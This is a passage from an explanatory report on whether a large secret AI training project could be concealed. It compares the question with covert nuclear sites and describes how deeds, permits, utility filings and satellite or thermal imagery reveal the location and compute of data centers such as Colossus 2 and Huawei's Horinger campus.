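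| Yongbyon enrichment plant, North Korea | About 2,000 centrifuges | Up to 19 months, to November 2010 | North Korea showed it to visiting American scientists |

Imagery alone didn't settle most of these cases, because it showed where a site was but not what it was for. American aircraft photographed the construction at Dimona in 1958, but the United States didn't establish what it was until late 1960, and Israeli officials at one point called it a textile plant. At Al Kibar, American analysts could see the building from above but couldn't tell what was in it. North Korea put its centrifuges into an existing building at Yongbyon, a nuclear complex that foreign analysts watched constantly.

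A state can also keep work secret after others have discovered the site. American inspectors visited Dimona several times in the 1960s without finding the underground plant where Israel separated plutonium. The public learned about it in 1986, when a former technician, Mordechai Vanunu, gave his account and photographs to a British newspaper.

Reactors are much easier to find than enrichment plants. A reactor for even a small weapons program has to produce about 30 MW of heat, according to Glaser and Niemeyer (2021) in *Nuclear Monitoring and Verification Without Onsite Access*, and would make about 8 kg of plutonium a year. Its buildings are large and distinctive enough for analysts to recognize in satellite images. Centrifuges, which enrich uranium by spinning it very fast, take up little space, use little electricity and need no cooling plant, so a state can put them underground. Plants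 that separate plutonium are also small. They release krypton-85, a radioactive gas that is a clear sign of what they do, but a worldwide network able to detect the gas from one small plant would be prohibitively expensive.

A large AI site is harder to conceal than a centrifuge plant because, like a reactor, it can't avoid giving off heat. The 85 MW needed to match the compute behind Grok 4 is almost three times the heat of Glaser and Niemeyer's small reactor. But an AI training site is easier to explain away than a reactor, because it can look like any of the world's other large data centers, most of which have no secret purpose, and it emits no equivalent of krypton-85.

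The table contains only sites that somebody found or that their owners revealed. It would omit a plant that a state kept secret for twenty years and then quietly dismantled, so the typical period of two to six years is probably too short. The Yongbyon plant looked so complete in 2010 that outside experts suspected North Korea had practiced at another site they didn't know about. Estimates of how large a covert AI site could be have to allow for such cases.

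### Proposals for an AI Manhattan Project

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, published its top recommendation, a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. Rivals therefore knew about the idea before there was any project to hide.

Gladstone AI, a company that advises on AI and national security, made a more detailed case the following April. After more than 100 interviews, Harris and Harris (2025) argued in *America's Superintelligence Project* that the Chinese Communist Party has "almost certainly" penetrated the leading American laboratories. One researcher told them that colleagues joked about being the leading Chinese AI laboratory. They say China may at times know more about OpenAI's latest advances than the American government does, because US agencies can't legally spy on American companies. Stalin supposedly knew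 more about the Manhattan Project than Truman did. Some of the evidence is public, such as the case of a former Google engineer who stole AI trade secrets, but the claim that every laboratory is compromised rests largely on anonymous interviews and is hard to check.

Harris and Harris want a new, fully secured data center of about a gigawatt, with guarded supply chains and vetted staff. Their main aim is to keep spies and saboteurs out of the site, which is much more realistic than keeping its existence secret.

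Berg and Ho (2025), in *How big could an "AI Manhattan Project" get?*, a study for Epoch AI, worked out how much computing such a project could buy. At its peak the Manhattan Project cost 0.4% of US GDP, which would now be about $122 billion a year. The Apollo program reached about 0.8%, or $244 billion. They took the larger figure and assumed three years of spending, with 80% going to hardware. Each dollar buys 30% more computing every year, so the three years together count as 1 + 1.3 + 1.69 = 3.99 years at the starting price. An H100 provides 2.2 × 10^10 FLOP per second per dollar in sixteen-bit arithmetic and twice that in eight-bit. The chips then run for 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, at 40% of their peak rate:

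$244 billion × 3.99 × 0.8 × 2.2 × 10^10 × 2 × 8.64 million × 0.4 ≈ 1.2 × 10^29 FLOP

Berg and Ho also made a second estimate, which assumes the government takes over most of the AI chips that American companies were on course to own. It would then have the equivalent of about 27 million H100 chips. They say these could do about 3 × 10^29 FLOP in 100 days, though at 40% of peak performance the result is closer to 1.8 × 10^29. Their headline figure is 2 × 10^29 FLOP by the end of 2027, or 400 times the compute used to train Grok 4.

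Berg and Ho's estimate for electricity looks too low. They say 27 million H100e would need 7.4 GW, more than New York City uses on average, and that gas-fired plants already planned for 2027 could supply it. But Colossus 2 gets 1,180 H100e from each megawatt of IT power, and at that ratio the chips would need about 23 GW. The gap may be partly because their calculation appears to treat a chip working at 40% of its peak rate as using only 40% of its peak power, when real chips use considerably more. The higher figure also fits the budget better, since three years of Apollo-level spending, at $38 billion per gigawatt, would pay for about 19 GW, or roughly fifteen sites the size of Colossus 2.

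Berg and Ho list other reasons for doubt. A war over Taiwan could cut off the supply of chips just when the government most wanted them, and developers need time for smaller test runs before attempting a very large one. Berg and Ho also leave open how secret the project would be, though its existence couldn't be kept secret at anything near the size they describe.

### Which conditions of 1942 to 1945 still hold

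The war itself helped keep the Manhattan Project secret. The official history that Aftergood describes attributes people's discretion mainly to patriotism and loyalty to the soldiers, and much less to fear of punishment. Another major war might produce the same attitude, but a government couldn't count on it in peacetime. The money would also be hard to hide. Secret budgets still exist, but the entire US intelligence budget has recently been a little over $100 billion a year, less than an AI project would cost at the Manhattan Project's share of GDP.

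The Army also had an advantage because nobody owned a uranium enrichment plant in 1942, so building one took nothing from existing owners or customers. AI chips already have owners and buyers. If a government took most of them, cloud companies would be unable to serve their customers, and shareholders would want to know why. A smaller project could avoid this by using chips that a friendly company had already bought, but it would have to fit into a site that outsiders probably knew about.

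Observers are much better equipped now than they were during the Manhattan Project. The first American spy satellites flew in 1960. According to Glaser and Niemeyer, the first civilian ones, in 1972, could make out details about 80 meters across. By 2021, they write, companies were selling images with details of about 30 centimeters and photographing the whole planet every day. Observers also now know what to look for. Raper named the right town and the right director, but the local guesses he reported were explosives, poison gas and the engine-stopping beam. The first was close, but nobody he quoted suggested an atomic bomb. Several companies now say openly that they are trying to build AGI, so an intelligence agency that noticed an unexplained gigawatt of electricity use would consider AI almost immediately.

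Compartmentalization, on the other hand, was the Manhattan Project's most useful method for hiding what a site was for, and it should work even better in a data center than it did at Oak Ridge. A technician who replaces pumps can't tell whether the chips are being used to answer customers' questions or to train a model for the military. Even the people who manage the computers may see only that a customer has reserved 50,000 chips until June.

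A secret AGI project would also be vulnerable to spies, as the Manhattan Project was. Los Alamos employed about 2,500 people at the end of the war, a tiny part of the whole project, and four of them gave the Soviet Union a great deal of help. The Soviets still had to make their own uranium and plutonium, and Wellerstein cites an estimate that they used about 600,000 people to build their bomb. But someone who steals a trained model needs only enough chips to run it.

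## What a gigawatt site leaves in public records and on the ground

Groves could take the land he wanted, spend money that most of Congress knew nothing about, and count on nearly every newspaper to keep quiet. A company building a data center in the United States has to ask an owner for land, a utility for electricity, the state for permission to run anything that burns fuel, and usually a local government for a tax break. Most of these requests produce a document that outsiders can read. Colossus 2 is a hard test of how much outsiders can learn from these documents, because xAI built it unusually fast and avoided some of the normal paperwork.

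### From the deed to the first chips

On March 7, 2025, the Greater Memphis Chamber, a business group, announced that xAI had bought a million-square-foot property in southwest Memphis, according to Reuters' *Elon Musk's xAI buys new property in Memphis amid supercomputer expansion* (2025). WREG, a Memphis television station, looked up the deed in county records and found that an xAI affiliate called CTC Properties had paid almost $80 million for several parcels on Tulane Road. Satellite images show that workers had started clearing land beside the existing building a week before the sale.

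Memphis Light, Gas and Water (MLGW), the city's utility, treats any request for 5 MW or more of electricity as a large load and requires the customer to pay for an engineering study of how the connection would affect the grid. The 85 MW needed to match the compute behind Grok 4 is seventeen times that threshold. The board of the Tennessee Valley Authority also had to approve the supply for Colossus 1, and did so at a meeting in November 2024 despite residents' worries about pollution, the public radio network LPM (2024) reported.

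In a public notice on May 5, 2025, MLGW (2025) wrote that xAI had first asked for 260 MW at Tulane Road and had since discussed up to 1.1 GW. So two months after the sale, anyone who read the utility's website could tell that this might become a gigawatt site. But xAI hadn't made a final request. On July 22, MLGW said it was supplying about half a megawatt there and wasn't powering Colossus 2, so the data center would need another source of electricity.

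A local reporter had found the site four days earlier. *xAI buys Southaven property* (Bakken, 2025) described a deed for 114 acres in Southaven, Mississippi, the site of a former power plant about 1.5 miles from Colossus 2 and across the state line. The buyer was a Wyoming company called MZX Tech LLC, and the stated price was $10. Few people would have recognized the company's name, but xAI's chief financial officer was named as its representative in an agreement about transmission lines. Trucks were already going in and out of the property.

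xAI rented many of its gas turbines from Solaris Energy Infrastructure, which is listed on the New York Stock Exchange and has to keep its investors informed. By September 16, Eliahou Ontiveros, Patel and Zhou (2025), in *xAI's Colossus 2*, could put most of the story together for the research firm SemiAnalysis. They had counted 119 chillers outside the building, found the power lines connecting it to Southaven, and learned from Solaris that xAI would have more than 1.1 GW of turbines by mid-2027. The first large group of chips began running about a month later. By then the location, the owner, the power source and the approximate size were all public.

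SpaceX, which bought xAI in February 2026, disclosed more when it filed to sell shares to the public. The filing gave the number and type of chips at the site. It also gave the terms on which Anthropic rents computing capacity at the two Memphis sites, including the price of $1.25 billion a month, according to *Colossus 1 & 2*, a profile by Cleanview, a company that tracks energy projects.

Company statements are less reliable when nobody is legally responsible for them. On January 17, 2026, Musk announced that Colossus 2 was operational and called it the "First Gigawatt training cluster in the world". Epoch AI estimates that it had 239 MW of IT power that week, or about a third of a gigawatt including cooling.

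### What permits contain

Air permits are often the most useful documents. Even a data center that gets all its electricity from the grid normally needs one, because its diesel backup generators pollute. The application gives the number and size of the generators, and often the address, the owner, the number of buildings planned and some blueprints. Since many developers install enough backup for the whole site, an analyst can add up the generators' capacity to estimate the site's peak power. Epoch AI cautions that this works less well for the largest AI sites, which increasingly have much less backup than the whole site would need.

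Turbines that supply a site's main power need an air permit too, but xAI found a way to start without one. On July 25, 2025, it told the Mississippi Department of Environmental Quality that it would use portable turbines until it had a permit for a permanent plant. Four days later, the department agreed that the turbines were exempt if they stayed on trailers and left within twelve months. The first ones arrived on August 1. Neither xAI nor the department announced any of this, according to the NAACP's *Notice of Intent to Sue for Violations of the Clean Air Act* (2026). The NAACP, a civil rights organization, is a party to the dispute, but its account relies on the department's correspondence, obtained through public records requests. The NAACP also had aerial photographs from October 31 that showed 18 turbines, and thermal images that showed at least nine of them running.

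The state published a draft permit for the permanent plant in January 2026, and its permit board approved 41 turbines in March, the Mississippi Free Press reported. Someone watching only permit notices would have learned about the power plant three months after Colossus 2 started using it.

Even close observers can misjudge the size of a site that everyone knows about, at least for a few weeks. When the NAACP and its lawyers sued in April, they believed there were 33 temporary turbines at Southaven. The state then confirmed 46, and Cleanview counted 59 in satellite images from mid-May. (The case continues after a federal judge refused in October to dismiss it, according to Earthjustice's *Illegal Pollution from Data Center Power Plants Shouldn't Harm Our Communities*.) The 13 turbines missing from the first count could generate about 250 MW.

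Water records help when a site cools its chips by evaporation. A permit document for one of Google's buildings in Omaha, Nebraska, gives a capacity of 144,480 gallons per minute for its cooling towers. Engineers allow three gallons per minute for each "ton" of cooling, which is 4,396 watts of heat, so the building can get rid of about 212 MW:

144,480 ÷ 3 × 4,396 W ≈ 212 MW

But this kind of evidence is becoming less common. Colossus 2 uses air to carry off its heat, and as of May 2025 xAI hadn't asked the Memphis utility for more water than the old warehouse had. At least six of the seven sites of Stargate, the data center project of OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank, will use closed loops that don't evaporate water, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026). At least three of the seven will also burn gas on site to avoid the long wait for a grid connection, so they will leave fewer records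 with the utility and more with the air regulator.

Other facts come from people who had no particular reason to hide them. Epoch AI has used a tax abatement agreement for a site called Goodnight, a contractor's comments about its work on Meta's Hyperion campus in Louisiana, and a grid operator's list of large new customers. The annual impact report from Crusoe, which built Stargate Abilene, gave the site's power capacity and number of chips.

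### How much warning an observer gets

In November 2025 Epoch AI estimated that the large American sites it tracked take 1 to 3.6 years from the start of construction to reach a gigawatt of facility power. Several of these times were forecasts, and the shortest was xAI's own plan for Colossus 2. Epoch AI's later estimates, with its usual allowance for cooling, suggest that Colossus 2 passed a gigawatt slightly later than planned, between April and June 2026, 13 to 15 months after land clearing began.

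| Site | Work began | Power, and when | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, first chips | February 2025 | 239 MW (IT), October 2025 | 8 months |
| Colossus 2, later | February 2025 | 946 MW (IT), June 2026 | 15 months |
| Stargate Abilene, Texas | Spring 2024 | 1.2 GW (facility), planned for summer 2026 | Over 2 years |
| Saline Township, Michigan | Late 2025 | 1.4 GW (facility), planned for late 2028 | 3 years |
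| Shackelford County, Texas | Summer 2025 | 2.0 GW (facility), planned for late 2028 | Over 3 years |

The planned dates are for whole campuses, and the first buildings open well before the last. Free low-resolution satellite images are available about every three days, clouds permitting, so an analyst already watching a piece of land should notice construction within a week or two of its start. The analyst then has a year or more before a new campus reaches a gigawatt. For individual buildings, Epoch AI assumes that operation starts 150 days after the roof is finished when it has no better information.

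Colossus 2 was faster mainly because xAI bought a finished warehouse and rented its power plant. A secret project could do the same, and it wouldn't have to grow to a gigawatt. The first group of chips at Colossus 2 came to 278,000 H100e. If they ran at 40% of their peak rate, they could have trained Grok 4 in less than four weeks:

5 × 10^26 FLOP ÷ (278,000 × 1.98 × 10^15 × 0.4 FLOP per second) ≈ 2.3 million seconds, or 26 days

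Adding this to the seven months between the purchase and the first chips gives eight to nine months from buying a warehouse to owning a model at the mid-2025 frontier. xAI had built Colossus 1 even faster, in 122 days. If a converted warehouse took as long to expose as Iran's plant at Fordow, the model would have been finished more than a year before the site was discovered.

### What developers keep quiet

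Most developers try harder than xAI did to stay anonymous while they buy land. They set up shell companies, send intermediaries who won't name their client, and buy options that tie up a property before any public review (Quartz, 2026). One landowner was offered 35 times the property's 1988 purchase price, but had to sign a nondisclosure agreement to learn who was behind the offer.

Local officials sign nondisclosure agreements (NDAs) too. Researchers in Virginia found them in at least 25 of 31 data center projects, according to Michigan Public's *Tech companies and local officials are covering data center talks in NDAs* (2026). NBC News' *How NDAs keep AI data center details hidden from Americans* (2025) describes a review of more than 30 proposals in 14 states, most of which involved both NDAs and apparent shell companies. Wisconsin Watch's *At least four local governments in Wisconsin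 signed data center secrecy deals* reports that officials signed NDAs for four of seven major projects in the state, and that officials in the other three communities also kept quiet.

The clearest example of how secrecy shortens the public's warning is in Rapides Parish, Louisiana, where the developer Applied Digital is building a campus that will use 300 MW in its first phase. State officials signed NDAs in December 2024, under the code names "Project Lightning" and "Project Pixel". Residents heard rumors about a year later but couldn't get answers. A local board approved the deal in April 2026, and the state announced it in May, before there was much to see on the site. The first computers could be running by mid-2027, which would give the public just over a year of warning, compared with about two and a half years for the officials.

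Applied Digital's chief executive, Wes Cummins, says NDAs are mainly a matter of securities law. News of a new campus could move the company's share price, and local officials who know about it might unknowingly break insider trading rules. That concern is real, but another Louisiana parish, West Feliciana, got a $10 billion data center without any NDAs and posted the whole contract on its website. In August 2026, Pennsylvania's governor banned NDAs for data center projects at the agencies he oversees, and legislators in several other states have proposed bans.

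A data center may not stay hidden for long once somebody knows roughly where to look. The *New York Times* alerted Epoch AI to some Amazon data centers in Madison County, Mississippi, but didn't provide an address. Epoch's analysts searched satellite images of the county until they found a large patch of freshly cleared land with long buildings that matched an Amazon data center they already knew in Indiana. In New Albany, Ohio, they were looking for part of Meta's Prometheus site when they found an Amazon site and a Microsoft site they hadn't known about.

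These methods depend on local rules and habits. Some American counties put every permit online and others publish very little, and Epoch AI says countries differ even more. Without permits, an analyst can measure what is already on a site but knows much less about what the owner will build next.

### China and the Gulf states

Analysts know much less about China's data centers. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) reports that published estimates of the country's total capacity differ by a factor of fifteen. The biggest tenant is ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, which uses about a fifth of the capacity and rents nearly all of what it uses. ByteDance is private, so it doesn't file the kind of report that revealed Colossus 2's finances, and several of the largest landlords are private too. Everlyn and colleagues, who sell data on the subject, have still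 mapped more than 1,000 facilities. They note that most of the sources are in Chinese, so some of what looks like secrecy from abroad may only be a language barrier.

Chinese builders also reportedly routinely finish 100 MW sites in under twelve months, with few public protests. Colossus 2 was built faster, but it was an exception in the United States. A foreign observer in China therefore has fewer documents to work from and, for a site of ordinary size, less time to find it before it is finished.

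Huawei's campus at Horinger in Inner Mongolia is among the largest in China. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) uses some company documents, but it estimates the site's power from cooling equipment visible in satellite images and its number of chips from Huawei's estimated sales. It puts the total at 81,000 H100e, with a range from 36,000 to 141,000. Analysts can check a similar estimate for Colossus 2 against the owner's chip count.

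In the Gulf states, outsiders may have to start with a company's funding and investors. In 2025, Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues thought xAI would probably build a large data center in Saudi Arabia, and they named a planned campus that had recently broken ground as a likely site. They based this on xAI's need for funds and its existing investors in the region. In Memphis, by contrast, they could use a supplier's accounts and a business group's announcements.

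### Voters and neighbors

On November 3, 2026, American voters decided 41 local ballot measures about data centers in 10 states, according to a CNBC count quoted in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). Supporters of limits won 40 of them (Bonatesta, *Voters favored limiting data center development in 40 of 41 local ballot*, 2026). Voters approved 27 measures against data centers, including five complete bans, and rejected 13 that would have helped or endorsed them. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a new review requirement. *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026) reports that Ohio had 21 of the measures and that 71% of Ohioans in an October poll favored a temporary ban on new construction.

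Some of the new rules will produce more records, because a town has to find out how much power a project will use before it can apply them. Four Ohio towns banned data centers that use more than 25 MW, and Grove City, near Columbus, now requires a public vote on any development that uses more than 20 MW. An 85 MW commercial site, which Epoch AI might well miss, would be far over the limit in all five places.

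Opposition can also push projects elsewhere. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues think xAI put its turbines in Mississippi because it had met so much resistance in Memphis. The move didn't help much, because opponents on both sides of the state line kept requesting documents and counting turbines. They were concerned about air pollution and would have done the same whatever the chips were used for.

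*Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026) attributes the rejections to anger over utility bills and pollution. Such anger makes it hard for a company to build a large site quietly, whatever it plans to compute there. A government building on a military base would generally need no rezoning and face no local vote, though people nearby would probably still hear the turbines.

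## How satellite images become estimates of computing power

Where analysts can't get permits or deeds, they can usually get overhead photographs. These show most cooling equipment but can't show the chips. Epoch AI uses the cooling equipment to estimate how much electricity a site's computers can use, then the number of chips, and finally the site's computing power in H100e.

### Finding and recognizing a data center

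The search usually starts with a lead, such as a news report, a social media post or an entry in someone else's database. Free images from Europe's Sentinel-2 satellites then help narrow down the location. Each pixel covers a square ten meters on a side, enough to show freshly cleared land or a very large new roof. Searching a whole country this way would be much harder. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, a trained imagery analyst doubts that anyone can pick out even very large data centers without already knowing roughly where they are, because the buildings look too generic.

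A big flat-roofed building could be a data center, a warehouse or a factory, so Epoch AI looks for three kinds of equipment around it. Cooling units are rectangular boxes with fans on top. Backup generators are plainer boxes in a row along the building, sometimes with exhaust stacks. In the United States, the substation, which takes power from the grid, looks like a gray slab covered in metal boxes and cables. In China it is often inside its own building, and the Federation of American Scientists found the same in the United Arab Emirates, where the heat may be the reason. If a building has only trucks and loading bays around it, it is probably a warehouse.

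Recognizing this equipment requires images with pixels about 50 centimeters across. Commercial suppliers charge between $15 and several hundred dollars per square kilometer for these images, so a newspaper or a residents' group can afford to check one site but not to search a province.

Cooling units also help distinguish AI data centers from ordinary ones. Huawei's Horinger campus has three zones of nearly identical three-story buildings. In an image from August 2026, Cottier and Bye saw many cooling towers and chillers on two roofs in the South zone. In the North zone, one roof had three towers and a few small chillers, and the roof next to it had no visible cooling. They concluded that the North zone probably had no powerful AI chips and left it out of their estimate. However, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes satellite images as unlikely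 to distinguish AI data centers from others. The comparison at Horinger was unusually easy because Huawei's buildings there are so similar.

### From fans to megawatts

With pixels of 30 centimeters or less, an analyst can count the cooling units, count the fans on each one and measure how wide the fans are. Epoch AI collected the specifications of hundreds of cooling products and found that these visible features predict fairly well how much heat a unit can remove. It uses one statistical model for air-cooled chillers and another for cooling towers. Two formulas turn the result into electricity:

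IT power = cooling capacity per unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

Facility power = IT power × peak PUE

The cooling capacity per unit is the most heat, in megawatts, that one unit can remove. The cooling overhead is a number slightly above 1 that accounts for heat from lights and power supplies, which the units have to remove along with the computers' heat. The peak PUE (power usage effectiveness) is the power capacity of the whole site divided by that of its computers. Epoch AI uses a peak PUE of 1.2 or 1.4 when it has no better figure. Google's average PUE in 2025 was only 1.09, but the peak figure has to be higher because cooling uses the most power on hot days.

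The Google building in Omaha is a good test of the first step because its permit gives the water flow of its cooling towers. It has seven towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters across. The model estimates their total capacity at 210.5 MW, or about 30 MW per tower, which is within 1% of the roughly 212 MW calculated from the flow in the permit.

But Epoch AI's *Google Omaha*, a page that tracks the site, lists only 79 MW of IT power for each building. Dividing the 210.5 MW of cooling capacity by an overhead of, say, 1.1 would give 191 MW, more than twice the listed figure. Some of the cooling towers may be spares for hot days and breakdowns, and some may cool ordinary servers. It is therefore safer to treat cooling capacity as an upper limit on a site's computing than as a measurement of it.

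### From megawatts to chips

Sometimes a company discloses how many chips it has installed. Epoch AI can then calculate the power without looking at the cooling, and it trusts the answer more:

IT power = number of chips × server power per chip × IT overhead

The server power per chip includes each AI chip's share of the power used by the rest of its server, such as memory, networking and ordinary processors. The IT overhead, a multiplier that Epoch AI sets at 1.14, covers computer equipment outside the AI servers. The first building at Stargate Abilene in Texas has about 50,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips and 103 MW of IT power. That is about 2.1 kilowatts per chip, or 1.8 without the IT overhead.

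Companies rarely disclose so much, so analysts usually have to go from power to chips:

Number of chips = IT power ÷ (chip power × server overhead × IT overhead)

Chip power is the maker's stated maximum for the AI chip alone, and server overhead is the power of a whole server divided by the power of its AI chips. For non-Nvidia chips, Epoch AI combines the two overheads into a single factor of 1.74. A chip rated at 800 watts would then count as about 1.4 kilowatts, and a 100 MW building would hold about 72,000 of them.

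This formula only works if the analyst knows which chip is inside, and a photograph of the roof doesn't help with that. Epoch AI infers it from estimates of who has bought which chips, assuming that they go into service about three months after the sale. If Microsoft opened a building in the spring of 2025, for instance, Epoch AI assumes it contains B200s. The final step converts the chips to the common unit:

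H100e = number of chips × operations per second per chip ÷ (1.979 × 10^15)

Analysts can easily misjudge computing power by a factor of two. Nvidia usually advertises a speed that assumes the chip can skip some of the zeros in a calculation. This is double the speed that most work achieves, so analysts have to halve it. Nvidia also sells a "superchip", the GB200, that contains two B200s. When a company announces 50,000 GB200s, it usually means 50,000 B200s, but not always.

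The type of chip can matter more than the amount of power. The table compares three Google sites that Epoch AI lists with the same IT power, using figures from its *Google Papillion* and *Google Council Bluffs (East)* pages and the Omaha page. TPUs are Google's own AI chips, and higher version numbers mean newer chips.

| Site | IT power (MW) | TPU versions | Compute (H100e) | H100e per MW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
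| Papillion, Nebraska | 237 | v4, v5e, v5p | 101,000 | 430 |
| Omaha, Nebraska | 237 | v5e, v5p, v6e, v7 | 199,000 | 840 |
| Council Bluffs (East), Iowa | 237 | v5e, v5p, v6e, v7 | 339,000 | 1,430 |

Council Bluffs has more than three times as much compute as Papillion on the same amount of electricity. Papillion's owner could close most of that gap by replacing its chips with newer ones over a few months, without changing anything on the roof.

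### Horinger from the roof down

Cottier and Bye had few documents to check the images of Horinger against. They found four apparently complete buildings with dense cooling, and their cooling model estimated the buildings' total IT power at 286 MW. The racks in that district are reportedly only about 76% full, so Epoch AI reduces its estimate for the four buildings to about 216 MW. Three of them, with 170 MW, were running by August 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*.

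Cottier and Bye based their chip counts on estimates of what Huawei was selling about four months before each building opened. They estimated 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B. Dividing 170 MW by this total gives 1.5 kW per chip, including power for all the other equipment. A 910C has about 0.76 times the performance of an H100, so the 910Cs provide 80,000 H100e and the 910Bs bring the total to 81,000.

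Cottier and Bye consider this plausible because it would mean Horinger had used about 11% of the 910Cs that Huawei had sold. This check is reasonable but weak, because the same sales estimates went into the chip count.

The site's peak speed is 81,000 × 1.979 × 10^15, or 1.60 × 10^20 operations per second. If Huawei used all of it for a single training run lasting 100 days (8.64 million seconds), and the chips did useful work at 40% of their peak rate, the run would come to:

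1.60 × 10^20 × 8.64 million × 0.4 ≈ 5.5 × 10^26 FLOP

This is about a tenth more than xAI used for Grok 4. Horinger isn't close to the frontier, since Colossus 2 has eighteen times as much compute. But in theory, Horinger could have repeated the largest known training run of mid-2025 in about 90 days.

Matching Grok 4 would take 52 days at the top of Cottier and Bye's range for the site's compute and 203 days at the bottom. The 40% is an assumption, and Huawei's chips might do worse. The calculation also counts 8-bit operations, as Epoch AI does for every site. A developer who needed the more precise 16-bit arithmetic would probably take about twice as long.

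### How far off the estimates can be

Product specifications suggest that a cooling unit's true capacity could be as much as double or half what the model predicts, depending on how the operator runs it. Epoch AI hasn't seen errors that large in practice. In the two cases where it learned the true cooling capacity, the model's estimate was almost exactly right. In other cases it had only less direct figures for comparison, such as an estimate from the number of chips, and the model's estimates were between 77% and 118% of those figures.

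These results somewhat overstate the model's accuracy, because Epoch AI had adjusted the model to fit the same reference data, and the largest error was bigger before the adjustment. Epoch AI's more cautious margin, a factor of 1.4 for about 80% of estimates, is a better guide to the error at a new site. That margin covers only power, and converting power to compute adds uncertainty about the chips.

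The best protection against error is several kinds of evidence. For Stargate Abilene, Epoch AI has six estimates of each building's facility power, some from company statements and others from its cooling and chip models. They range from 139 to 190 MW, and it settled on 147. In September 2026 an Oracle executive told investors that six of the eight buildings, with 618 MW, had been delivered to the customer. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* notes that this is exactly six times the 103 MW it lists for each building. But the 103 MW figure came from the builder, Crusoe, so the match shows that two companies gave consistent figures and is little evidence of how well anyone can estimate power by counting fans.

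At Colossus 1, which uses both cooling towers and chillers, the Federation of American Scientists reports that Epoch AI's cooling-based estimates ran from about 200 to 500 MW, against a published capacity of 300 MW. The substations gave a more precise answer. In 2024 the Memphis utility had labeled a satellite image to show where it would build a 150 MW substation. A later image showed another one of about the same size, so an observer could guess that it would also supply 150 MW, and the utility's plans confirmed this. The first of the pair was actually delivering 142 MW. (The analyst who wrote the federation's report had also worked on Epoch AI's database, so this isn't an outside test of the method.)

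The worst error Epoch AI has described came from misidentifying equipment. Microsoft's Fairwater data center in Wisconsin has 172 fans, each 20 feet across according to Tom's Hardware. Epoch AI mistook them for cooling towers, and the model gave an estimate of 1.5 GW. The fans actually blow air over closed pipes. Microsoft's *Made in Wisconsin* says that more than 90% of the site is cooled by liquid that circulates in a closed loop and never evaporates. The estimate was too high because evaporation removes so much heat that one fan on a wet tower can do the work of several on dry coils.

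Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin* now gives 369 MW for the first building, about a quarter of the original estimate of 1.5 GW, and doesn't list the cooling model among its evidence. Epoch AI noticed the mistake because the original figure was absurdly high for a building of that size, but it might not have noticed an error of 50%.

The cooling model, which is the main method of estimation, doesn't cover Amazon's standard data centers. These buildings have no obvious fans outside, yet one can hold tens of thousands of Amazon's Trainium chips. Epoch AI expects this design to become less practical as chips are packed more tightly. For now, though, Amazon is one of the world's largest builders of AI data centers and routinely uses the design, without trying to hide the buildings.

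### Telling whether a site is running

Satellite images are most useful when they show change. In October 2024 Khazna, a developer in the United Arab Emirates, announced that it had broken ground on a 100 MW data center in Ajman. The Federation of American Scientists compared Khazna's announcements with satellite images. A Sentinel-2 image from the day before the announcement showed the outline of the site and disturbed earth, so that claim was accurate. In April 2025 Khazna said the steel structures were complete, but an image from earlier that month showed that builders hadn't finished laying the foundations. The metal framework still looked incomplete in late August. Khazna had originally promised to open the data center by September 2025, but later moved the completion of the first phase to December 2026.

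Someone who hadn't heard of the project would have learned little from the early images in the same record. In May 2024, five months before the announcement, the site was next to a new housing development and had two fenced construction yards and some white storage units, but nothing that identified it as a future data center.

Once construction ends, an analyst has to look for smaller signs that a building is in use. At Horinger, Cottier and Bye saw what looked like water vapor above a cooling tower. They also saw colored "ghosts" around some fans, which appear when a satellite records different colors at slightly different moments and the blades move in between. Parked cars also help a little. Horinger's fourth building showed none of these signs, and a local government notice implied that it was complete but not yet in use, so Cottier and Bye expected it to open in December.

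Heat is more direct evidence that a site is in use. Chips that run around the clock give off heat day and night, and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests looking for buildings whose temperature barely changes between the two. SatVu (2025), which sells thermal satellite images, published a 3.5-meter-resolution image of a bitcoin-mining site in Rockdale, Texas. SatVu advertised it as showing "near-real-time activity", though according to *Satellites reveal heat leaking from largest US cryptocurrency mining center* the image was probably about two years old. That article puts the site's power at 700 MW, which would place it among the five largest AI sites if it ran AI chips. A thermal image can therefore show that a large computing site is in use without showing whether it is used for AI.

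SatVu launched its second thermal satellite in March 2026, and the Federation of American Scientists expects its images to be sharp enough to show useful details of a data center. Drones already get much closer. SynMax's *Thermal Confirms Load at Microsoft's Fairwater MKE04* (2026) describes a drone flight over Fairwater on August 20, two months after Microsoft declared the first facility fully operational. Only part of the cooling equipment beside one hall was warm, so SynMax concluded that the hall was running below full power. A second hall gave no strong signal, but its cooling units are mounted on the sides, mostly out of view of an overhead camera.

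The flight took place around midday in bright sun, which warmed the roofs and idle equipment and weakened the contrast. SynMax, which sells these surveys, lists only 114 MW for the two halls, less than a third of Epoch AI's figure for the first building alone, even though the site is one of the best documented in the country. The thermal images can't resolve this disagreement because they show which equipment is warm but not how many megawatts of heat it is removing.

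### How much of the world's compute this covers

In November 2025 Epoch AI's database covered 13 American sites with about 15% of the world's AI compute. By September 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, it covered 86 sites and its share of world compute had risen to 44%. In late November 2026 it covered 99 sites with a combined 15.7 GW of IT power, and its estimated share for December 3 was 46%. The later additions raised the share less than the early ones, probably because they were smaller and the world total kept growing.

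The latest coverage figure still has a wide 90% range, from 30% to 79%. Epoch AI calculates coverage by comparing the compute at the sites it tracks with its estimate of all the AI chips ever sold, so errors in either number affect the result. Much of the missing half is probably in ordinary commercial buildings that nobody has studied yet, since Epoch AI mostly leaves out data centers that opened before 2024 and has searched more thoroughly in the United States than elsewhere. A deliberately concealed site would also be in that half, but the coverage figure can't show whether one exists.

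### What no image shows

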